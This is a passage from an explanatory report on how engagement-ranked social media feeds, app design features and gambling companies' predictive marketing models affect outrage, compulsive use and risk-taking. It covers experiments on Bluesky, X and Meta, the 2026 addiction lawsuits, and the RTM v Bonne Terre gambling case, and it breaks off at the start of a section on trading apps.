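A third kind of misperception did fit the theory. People on the engagement feed perceived more dislike of the other party in their network than people on the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. The two groups' own opinions on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues differed by around one point or less on a 100-point scale of extremity, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But a referee of Brady's manuscript read the results as showing that the chronological feed lowered people's own animosity as well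 as the animosity they perceived in others.

People can believe that everyone else has become more extreme even when nobody has. A study of individual harm would miss this group effect. Someone who thinks the other side is full of hatred may avoid talking to them, which makes the false impression less likely to be corrected.

### Why an engagement feed did not raise engagement

The engagement feed did not make participants significantly more likely to like, share, comment on or post outraged, moral or toxic content. Such actions were rare, and a few users accounted for most of them. Because of this rarity, the data rule out only very large changes for most kinds of content, such as a fall of 50 to 70% or a rise of 100 to 175%.

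The number of weekly logins did not differ between the feeds either, but participants had agreed to log in twice a day and to like, share, comment or post at least three times a week. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a feed keeps people on the site.

However, most participants saw more outrage without showing any sign of reacting to it. The posts rose in the ranking largely because other people reacted to them. For most users, the harm seems to come from exposure to posts that provoke other people, rather than from the feed exploiting a weakness of their own.

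Bluesky users also seem to have preferred a quieter feed. After the election, people on the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed, and they logged in about as often. This fits the Twitter users' lack of enthusiasm for the political posts that the algorithm chose. But enjoyment was one of many exploratory outcomes, and the difference appeared only after the election, which most of Bluesky's left-leaning users had wanted the other side to win. The third feed also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them people liked.

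### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Bluesky researchers built an algorithm that resembled commercial ones, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X's actual algorithm, run without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological "Following" feed and an algorithmic "For you" feed. Gauthier and colleagues paid American users to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

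About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest the algorithmic one. This allowed two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and the other on switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
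| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

People who switched the algorithm on gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These shifts are modest, but they occurred over only seven weeks, and many political views barely move.

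Switching the algorithm off did not undo these effects, and a lack of participants isn't the reason, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely cause in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news media. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who later switch the algorithm off keep following these accounts, so they still see their posts in the chronological feed.

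Milli and colleagues suspected this process, in which a user's "own choices" come to include earlier choices by the algorithm. It also makes the chronological feed a weaker baseline, because after someone has used a ranked feed for years, the newest posts from the accounts they follow no longer show what they would have seen if they had never used one.

The difference may also reflect who started on the chronological feed. These people had mostly switched away from X's default setting, and may be easier to influence than other users. Or they may have had more to learn from an algorithm they rarely used, while its regular users had already changed as much as they were going to. The experiment can't fully separate these possibilities because it assigned people's new feed but not their original one.

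The experiment is also weaker evidence about outrage than about political influence. It shows that the algorithm increased engagement and changed some views, but not that it did so by making people angry. X may have promoted conservative posts because they drew more engagement, because of other choices in its design, or both. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

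### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

The best-known evidence against a strong effect comes from several large experiments that academics ran with Meta on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior…?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave tens of thousands of people either the usual feed or a chronological one for three months.

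People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on polarisation, including affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party. Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

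These samples were far larger than those on Bluesky or X, so a small effect would have been easier to detect. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that changing a feed for a few months will noticeably calm an electorate.

Critics have questioned whether the "usual feed" in the experiment was typical. Around the election, Meta introduced temporary emergency measures to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that these measures reduced misinformation in the comparison feed. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

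The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources the most. The emergency measures may have provided some of the protection from misinformation that readers could easily attribute to Facebook's normal algorithm. The criticism weakens the null result on attitudes less, because the measures were in force for only part of the three months and nobody knows whether the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's views more. But the measures did make the two feeds more alike in one respect, which would make any effect harder to find.

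Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation. Meta's participants were already using a ranked feed before the experiment, so it could test only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Switching it off on X did not change attitudes either. Meta's result is therefore compatible with the algorithm having influenced people years earlier and changed their list of friends and pages. The two experiments do not conflict on dislike of the other party, however, because the X experiment found no effect on it even when people switched the algorithm on.

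In another experiment on X, small changes in exposure to hostile political posts altered feelings towards the opposing party within days. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the company's involvement, according to Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They may have found an effect where studies that replaced the whole feed did not because they moved only one kind of post up or down. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had less incivility but more politics. Even a targeted change may have little effect over a longer period, as a six-month trial of alternative rankings across three platforms reduced affective polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

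All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because those rank well, and language models learn to do the same, those posts will appear in both the ranked and the chronological feeds. Comparing the two feeds would therefore not show how ranking changes what gets posted.

### Exposure, attitudes and behaviour

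| Experiment | Exposure | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Milli and colleagues | Angrier and more hostile posts | Slightly worse view of the out-group just after reading | Not measured |
| Bluesky, Brady, Doyle and colleagues | More outrage and politics | Others seem more hostile; views on issues unchanged | No detectable change |
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | More conservative posts, fewer from news media | More conservative on some current issues | More use; new accounts followed |
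| Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues (algorithm switched off) | More political and untrustworthy posts; fewer uncivil ones on Facebook | No detectable change | Much less time spent |

The strongest evidence is that ranking by engagement exposes people to more outrage. Independent researchers found this on both Twitter and Bluesky, using different methods and comparison feeds. Facebook's ranked feed also had more incivility than its chronological one, although it had less political content. The effect depends on the platform and on what its algorithm rewards, but researchers no longer have to infer it only from the fact that people share angry posts.

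Effects on attitudes are smaller and more specific. A feed can change what people think about a current event, or about how much others hate each other, without changing their party loyalty. Studies that measure only polarisation would not detect either change. People in the Twitter audit reported their reactions seconds after reading a post, so those reactions may fade.

Experiments on X and at Meta found that ranked feeds get people to spend more time on a platform. There is much less evidence that these feeds make ordinary users angrier. None of the experiments traced the extra time to particular posts, so it could come from friends' photographs as easily as from political fights.

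The Twitter users' judgement of political posts is still the best sign that a feed went against what people wanted. That judgement is an average over 806 people, and nobody measured beforehand how strongly each was drawn to outrage. To show that a feed exploited that trait, a study would need to find that the people most drawn to outrage supplied most of the extra engagement and regretted it afterwards.

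## Endless feeds and compulsive use

In the experiments on X and at Meta, ranked feeds kept people on the service for longer. Some of the extra time probably comes from better posts, but some may come from habits that people would rather not have. An app's layout could contribute to those habits as much as its choice of posts.

### How a feed could form a habit

A habit starts with a cue, such as a notification, a queue or a dull meeting. The user responds with an easy action, like opening the app or swiping, and sometimes gets a reward, such as a funny video or a message from a friend. After enough repetition, the cue sets off the action with little thought.

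*A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on several app features that make this loop quicker and easier. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts and autoplay starts the next video, so users never reach a point where they have to decide whether to go on. Pulling down to refresh is a familiar gesture with an uncertain result. Notifications bring people back after they leave.

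The uncertainty matters because it can make a habit harder to unlearn. In the simplest models of reward learning, a person has an estimate *V* of how rewarding an action is, and corrects it after each result *r*:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here α is the speed of learning. If every check of the phone turned up something good, a few empty checks in a row would be a clear sign that something had changed. But suppose rewards come unpredictably, as they do from a slot machine, and only one check in ten is rewarding. Ten checks in a row will then all be empty 35% of the time by chance (0.9 to the power of 10), so a dull day gives the user little reason to stop looking.

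The same kind of model can describe posting, with likes as the reward. It predicts that people will post again sooner when likes come in faster. But someone who enjoys showing photographs to friends would do the same, so even a perfect fit to people's posting would not show that they post compulsively.

Infinite scroll and autoplay work the same way for everyone and don't require AI. The learned ranking determines what appears at the next swipe, and it adapts to each user. It can strengthen a habit by making rewards more frequent. The rewards remain unpredictable even if nobody intends it, because the ranking's predictions are never perfect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a typical user's feed on one of China's largest short-video apps contains about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches about 120 for five seconds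 or more. If watching for five seconds is a sign of interest, fewer than a third of the videos interest the user.

### Separating the interface from the ranking

Experiments can separate the effects of the interface from those of the content by changing only one. In a randomised experiment on Netflix that Dong and colleagues describe, turning off autoplay reduced both daily viewing and session length. The catalogue stayed the same, so this effect came from the interface. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted autoplay back, as some missed the convenience and others valued the extra moment to think.

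Time spent can also be a poor measure of control. Twitter users in one study felt more in control when they had filters and a marker showing that no new posts were left, but they spent about as long on the site as before. SwitchTube, an experimental app for watching YouTube, let people switch between a mode for focused viewing and one for exploring recommendations. Its users felt more in control and more satisfied than people whose app centred on recommendations.

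Other researchers have changed only the ranking, as Guess and colleagues did at Meta. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a larger experiment that replaced ranked posts with random ones, with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the users most interested in those posts spent less time on the app.

This suggests that personalised ranking had been keeping those users there. But they also engaged more with the toxic posts they still saw, which looks more like a strong preference than a habit the ranking had imposed. Random posts are also a very low baseline, because almost any sensible ranking would hold people for longer, whether or not it exploited them.

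In a smaller study, 88 TikTok users had their normal feed for one week and a less personalised one the next. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported more self-control, but they also enjoyed it less. Personalisation seems to have made the feed both more enjoyable and harder to resist, and the same videos may have done both. However, everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could come from taking part in a study or from differences between the two weeks.

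### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how ranking can affect use even when a company is trying to reduce it. In spring 2022, the Chinese app had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*

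The function *f* is the app's usual score, based on predicted engagement. The constant *b* is the boost, which ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The interface was the same for everyone.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. These users' responses to the reminders gave the system new data, and it then recommended more celebrity videos.

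The effect is large enough to warrant some caution. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came from the additional 16.2% who received one, their late-night use must have risen by about nine tenths of the average user's late-night use (14.75 ÷ 16.2). People awake at that hour are probably heavy night-time users, but that is still a large increase for one clip of less than 30 seconds.

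It's also unclear whether the app exploited anyone. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between videos and people's preferences, and a defender of the app could say the same. Someone still watching at 3 a.m. might have disagreed the next morning, but the experiment measured only behaviour.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) directly tested whether people use social media more than they want to. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

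Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it later, and a self-control problem, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested each part with a separate randomised treatment.

To test for habit, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Without habit formation, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

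To test self-control, the researchers let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. In most cases, people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, but use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. By the final weeks, 78% of these participants still had limits that constrained them. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

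The two forces also reinforce each other. When people use an app more than they intended, the extra use strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. The results of the payment experiment allow a rough calculation of how much this adds:

- For each minute that people cut during the paid weeks, they used 0.34 minutes less in the next period (19 ÷ 56) and 0.21 less in the one after (12 ÷ 56).
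- If the effect keeps shrinking at this rate, the later reductions add up to about 0.92 minutes.
- A permanent improvement in self-control that saves 22 minutes a day at first would therefore save about 42 minutes a day in the long run (22 × 1.92).

The full economic model used by Allcott and colleagues gives a similar estimate of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time participants spent on these apps.

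The average hides large differences between people, though most were affected to some degree. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People were partly aware of the problem. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. Yet those who knew payments were coming barely cut down beforehand, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. They seem to have understood that they were forming a habit but did not act on it.

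The experiment is good evidence of compulsive use because it relies on what people did to restrain themselves, not only on what they said. Its weaknesses are that it took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, its participants were volunteers, and its surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Limits would probably have had less effect without this guidance. Gentzkow has also consulted in litigation for clients including Facebook, although the findings hardly favour the company.

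A bigger problem for the question of exploitation by AI is that nobody changed what the apps showed, so the 31% includes the effects of ranking, infinite scroll, notifications, friends' messages and everything on the web. Researchers could estimate how much ranking contributes by offering time limits to people with ranked and unranked feeds. If people with ranked feeds set stricter limits or paid more for them, this would suggest that ranking makes self-control harder.

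### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Psychiatrists disagree about whether social media can be addictive in the medical sense. Allcott and colleagues note that the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, whose definition is still contested. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder. The economic definition of addiction is easier to measure but much broader, and could apply to someone who eats a few too many biscuits every evening.

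Estimates of how many people are addicted therefore depend heavily on what people are asked. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, the number of young adults who believed they were addicted was five times the number who reached the standard threshold. In the baseline survey of the phone experiment, 41% said they often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, and 84% at least one sign of moderate addiction. The moderate signs include checking the phone on waking up and using it to relax before sleep, which people can do every day without having a problem.

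Sceptics can also point out that people in the experiment cut down easily. A modest payment reduced use by more than a third, and an optional timer reduced it by a sixth. The average participant, at least, doesn't seem to have lost control completely. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better.

Paying people to use social media less raised a general measure of their wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

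But an activity can be worthwhile overall and still take more time than people want to spend on it. About 40% of participants wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, and the demand for time limits shows that many of them meant it. "Compulsive use" describes this better than "addiction" because it doesn't imply a medical diagnosis. It also fits the research on design. Dong and colleagues, one of whom has worked as a paid expert witness in cases about social media, say the effects of design features have been easier to demonstrate than addiction.

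The 13% who lost more than 100 minutes a day could include people a clinician would consider ill, but the experiment didn't diagnose anyone. It also excluded people under 18, who are the main subject of the lawsuits.

### The cases of 2026

Section 230, a 1996 law, has protected American websites from liability for what their users post. People who say social media harmed them now try to get around it by suing over the design of the apps. European regulators have also started to focus on design.

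| Decision | What it decided | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| California jury, March | Meta and YouTube were negligent and harmed one young woman | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
| European Commission on TikTok | Addictive design appears to break EU law | Preliminary finding |
| European Commission on Meta, July | The design of Instagram and Facebook appears to break EU law | Preliminary finding |
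| Federal judge on California's SB 976, 5 August | The companies' free-speech challenge will probably fail | Judge refused to block key parts of the law |
| New Mexico judge, August | Meta created a public nuisance | Order to pay $567 million and protect young users |
| Federal appeals court, 10 August | Thousands of lawsuits can go ahead | Cases return to the lower court |

A jury examined compulsive use most directly in the California case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use. After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta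 and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

The verdict is a legal decision about one person's case, not a scientific finding that these apps are addictive. A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, based on the evidence the two sides present, and whether a company was careless, which is partly a judgement about what companies owe their users. A scientist would want to know how often such harm occurs, how large it is, and whether it would have happened without the feature in question. No trial can show how Kaley's childhood would have gone without autoplay, and the jury did not have to work out how much of the harm came from the interface and how much from the ranking.

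However, the jury had a detailed account of one person's life, which most research lacks. A small average effect in an experiment doesn't rule out that a particular child suffered badly. The verdict is therefore compatible with all the research above, including the sceptical findings.

On 9 June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. The verdict stands during the appeals, but her ruling adds no new evidence about addiction. An appeal would also mostly concern the law, including whether claims about design can avoid Section 230.

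In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the harm from social media comes from its content, not its design. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying. It would still have infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but he says nobody would become addicted.

The example shows that these features need appealing content to have an effect, but they may still increase use when the content is appealing. The Netflix experiment tested this by turning off autoplay and changing nothing else, and people watched less. Masnick's argument is stronger against claims about ranking, because a ranking algorithm works by choosing content. His legal concern applies even if a feature does contribute to compulsive use, because letting people sue over it could expose small websites to lawsuits about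 how they arrange posts.

### Other rulings and what they tested

The New Mexico order involves much more money but is harder to connect to compulsive use. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that the $567 million is to go into a mental health fund for teenagers. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. A judge can find one without deciding that any particular user was addicted, so the size of the August order is not an estimate of the damage that endless feeds do. In March, a New Mexico jury had also ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that was for enabling child exploitation, which is a different harm from compulsive use.

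The federal appeals court tested even less of the science. It denied an appeal by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, which had argued that Section 230 gave them immunity, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*, puts the number of cases at more than 3,000. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims. The ruling could eventually lead to better evidence, because lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal research that outsiders would otherwise never see.

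The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can act on a platform's failure to manage a risk without showing that a feature harmed a particular person. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports a preliminary finding against Meta over features that the Commission said encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. This finding comes closer than the American cases to addressing who is vulnerable. However, it is the Commission's own case against Meta, and the company can reply before any final decision.

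Of these measures, only California's SB 976 directly targets learned ranking. It bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and defines such feeds as streams personalised using a user's past behaviour. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, companies must assess whether a user is a minor. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that arranging a feed is a form of free speech.

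Judge Edward Davila disagreed, as *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. Davila accepted that a decision to ban content about self-harm expresses a value, but he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts they will watch them, not because its managers want to say that cats are good.

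This reasoning helps the law survive, but it is in tension with the claim that such feeds are addictive. If a feed only reflects people's interests, its defenders can say that it gives them what they want. But those interests are only "perceived", because the system infers them from behaviour and cannot distinguish an interest from a habit. Davila was deciding whether the companies were likely to win on free speech, so he did not have to settle which of the two a feed reflects, and he did not rule on whether personalised feeds harm children.

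If the law takes full effect, it could supply some of the missing evidence. Many teenagers would lose personalised ranking but keep infinite scroll and autoplay, so researchers could see how much of their use depended on the ranking. The one-hour limit would complicate the comparison, because it would reduce use regardless of what the feed contained. Researchers could still measure how often teenagers open the app, whether they reach the limit, and how many ask their parents to turn personalisation back on.

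## Betting and trading apps and risk-taking

Gambling can become a recognised disorder, and psychiatrists mostly agree on this even when they disagree about social media. Betting companies also record every stake and loss, so they can optimise directly for revenue instead of viewing time. Outsiders rarely see how they do this, but a former customer of Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online betting and casino business, learned a lot about its methods by suing it.

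Critics of the industry often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the design of gambling products makes people take more risks, that models can recognise people with a gambling problem, and that a system trained to raise revenue or engagement has in fact targeted such people. The lawsuit *RTM v Bonne Terre* is relevant mainly to the third claim, which is the hardest to establish.

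### What the company knew about one customer

The courts call the man RTM to protect his identity. According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he was a problem gambler during the two years the case covers and had overcome the problem by early 2019. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* puts his reported losses at more than £45,000 over ten years. Sky was his main gambling site but not his only one.

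At any one time, Sky held around 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously. They included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". The marketing team used them to sort customers into groups and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Decision Marketing describes several that the company had to disclose:

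- One predicted whether someone who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them.
- Another predicted whether a bingo player would try side games.
- Others picked out customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

The models of abnormal activity are the most troubling because they led to better offers for unusually heavy players, the same people someone would check first for signs of a gambling problem.

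RTM opened his account in April 2017 and at first received no marketing. Sky's records show that he opted in on 26 July, though he could not remember doing so, and the emails began two days later. They came about twice a day on average. Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler* reports that Sky selected him for 114 email campaigns in August 2018 and that he had to accept some of the offers quickly. He often responded to marketing while he was already playing. The company measured customers' responses and used them in later marketing, which the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

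Sky also had a safeguard that stopped marketing to customers at high risk, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM. The judge found that its financial triggers were so high that a man of his modest means could not have reached them, even by spending all the money he could get. Betting records show much less about what a customer can afford than about what he spends. Sky's marketing models had labelled RTM "high value". According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, Sky's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk.

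### How far this shows exploitation

Like the California jury in Kaley's case, the High Court examined one person's vulnerability in detail. The evidence also shows that models rated RTM favourably for behaviour caused by his gambling problem. The judge found that Sky used the record of his gambling to encourage him to gamble more.

But nobody has established how much more he gambled because of the marketing. The judge left compensation for a later hearing, and a man with a gambling compulsion might have lost the same money without any emails. His history alone can't show whether he would have, because it has no control group. Sky could have measured the effect by withholding marketing from a random group of customers and comparing their gambling with that of the rest, but an outsider can't run that experiment.

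It is also unclear how much the models did by themselves. Marketing staff ran the campaigns, not a recommender system that learned on its own whom to pursue. A person could look at a list of abnormally active customers and decide to send them a bonus. The models made that decision easier to carry out, and their predictions gave staff no reason not to send the bonus.

The judge called the profiling "parasitic" because it depended on collecting the data and sending the marketing and had no purpose apart from them, so it could not be lawful if they were not. Press reports emphasised the word, which sounds like a finding that the company exploited an addict, but she did not use it in that sense. In a separate investigation, Britain's data regulator reprimanded Sky in 2024 for its use of advertising cookies but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. That finding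 does not rule out exploitation, which can occur without intent.

RTM's reaction to the emails also shows why responses are a poor guide to what someone wants. The judge accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it. RTM told the court that "all I wanted to do was gamble", and that he knew he was heading for ruin. A model trained on his clicks would have had evidence of the craving but not of this knowledge.

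### Whether a compulsive gambler can consent

The legal question was whether RTM had validly consented to Sky's marketing, not the broader question of whether Sky had exploited him. British law requires a person's consent before a company places advertising cookies on their device or sends them marketing emails, and Sky also relied on RTM's consent for its marketing profiles. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that he had not validly consented.

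Collins Rice considered what RTM actually understood and wanted, whether he had consented freely, and what evidence Sky had of this. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice without thinking. When Sky asked customers to consent again in 2018, it made them scroll through the terms and tick boxes, and its records show that he ticked them all. The judge thought this second process was good enough for most people. RTM's consent still fell short, in her view, because it was bound up with his craving to gamble. She said the case might be finely balanced, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) points out that she confined the decision to its facts.

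The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026 on all five of Sky's grounds. It held that consent depends on what a person communicates. A company must show that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from what passed between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship, without asking what was in the customer's mind or whether a vulnerability impaired his choice.

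Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, reasoned that companies could never be sure of complying with the High Court's test, because no system of tick boxes can detect a hidden addiction or a blackmailer forcing the customer to click. He also thought the High Court had treated Sky unfairly by deciding the case on a theory that RTM's lawyers had not argued.

Like revealed preference, this test goes by what a person does. It is stricter in one way, because a court must also examine what the company told the customer and whether he had a real option to refuse, neither of which is recorded in an engagement log.

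The appeal court also corrected the facts, finding no evidence that Sky used cookie data for the emails and offers RTM complained about. Sky built its profiles mainly from his transactions. The betting records any bookmaker has to keep would have been enough for much of this profiling, and rejecting cookies would not have protected him.

The Court of Appeal did not decide whether Sky treated RTM fairly, and his claims about fairness still have to go back to the High Court. Warby suggested that it might be unfair for a company to process someone's data when it knew, or should have known, that the person could not choose freely. Sky's lawyers had similarly accepted that a company could not claim a "legitimate interest" in marketing to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know he was one, but the High Court never decided whether Sky had such grounds.

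The law on consent may change again. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court partly granted RTM permission to appeal on 28 September. RTM had asked the court to decide, among other things, whether consent has a subjective element.

This marketing took place from 2017 to 2019. Sky says it has changed its controls significantly since then, and the judge accepted that the industry's practices had developed. The case shows that fairly ordinary predictive models were enough to keep offers going to a man who was losing control, but it isn't evidence of what betting companies now do with newer AI.

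### Why revenue leads to heavy gamblers

In *Gambling Harm – Time for Action* (2020), a committee of the House of Lords put the share of the industry's profits that comes from problem gamblers and people at risk of becoming so at 60%. They made up 5% of gamblers. On those figures, each of them is worth about 28 times as much to the industry as each of the others:

(60 ÷ 5) ÷ (40 ÷ 95) ≈ 28

American data show a similar concentration of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that, in a study of more than 700,000 online gamblers, the 3% who lost the most supplied almost half of net revenue.

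A model that ranks customers by expected revenue will therefore put many people with a gambling problem near the top, as in the invented example of the 1,000 users. Marketing spending also favours these customers, because a bonus costs the company roughly the same whoever receives it but brings in far more from someone who will keep playing.

Heavy spending isn't always problem gambling. Some people who lose a lot can afford it and enjoy it, and the American figure doesn't show how many of the 3% had a problem. Estimates for problem gamblers also depend on surveys, in which people may misreport their symptoms and losses. Concentrated revenue gives a company a motive to target heavy spenders and can steer an optimiser towards them, but it isn't evidence that either has targeted a particular group.

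### Features that keep people betting

Some gambling products encourage risk-taking without any model of the customer. One way they do this is through near misses, which are losses that resemble wins, such as when a slot machine stops one symbol away from the jackpot. Luke Clark and colleagues tested near misses on ordinary volunteers in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), using a simple two-reel machine. The volunteers found near misses less pleasant than other losses, yet near misses made them keener to continue when they had picked the symbol themselves. This is another gap between wanting and liking, and it appeared within a few minutes.

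It is less certain whether near misses make people play for longer. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2020) reviews decades of research and reports new experiments with pigeons and people. It found little support for the idea that a near miss rewards the player the way a small win does. The urge to keep playing that people report after a spin may not change how many more spins they make.

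There is better evidence that slot machines can make people misread their losses. On a modern machine a player can bet on many lines at once, stake £1, get 30p back and still see flashing lights and hear a winning tune. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) measured sweating in 40 novice players for *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*. The players sweated about as much after these disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses. Later experiments found that players who had many disguised losses overestimated how often they had won. People who misjudge this can't properly decide whether to keep playing, even if they have no special taste for risk. In 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission banned online slots from presenting such losses as wins.

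Faster play increases the amount a gambler can expect to lose in an hour. If a slot game keeps 4% of stakes on average, a player who bets £1 every 2.5 seconds makes 1,440 bets an hour and can expect to lose £57.60. Betting every 5 seconds halves that loss. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors* (Harris and Griffiths, 2018) reviewed the experiments and found that people generally prefer faster games and find them more exciting, particularly if they have a gambling problem. Several of the studies found that fast games were harder to stop playing. The studies were mostly small, and many used laboratory games with low stakes.

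These findings make Sky's models look more concerning. A bet on the final score takes an afternoon to settle, but a customer who bets during the match can place another every few minutes. The risk comes from this design, and a model that predicts who will take up in-play betting helps the company find customers it can move to the faster product through marketing. No experiment has tested the targeting and the product's effects together, though, and many football fans who start betting during matches will never develop a gambling problem.

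### Points and popular shares in trading apps

Trading apps have also borrowed from games, with points, lists of popular shares and feeds of other people's trades. Many brokers earn money each time a customer trades, so engagement brings them revenue even when it costs the customer money.

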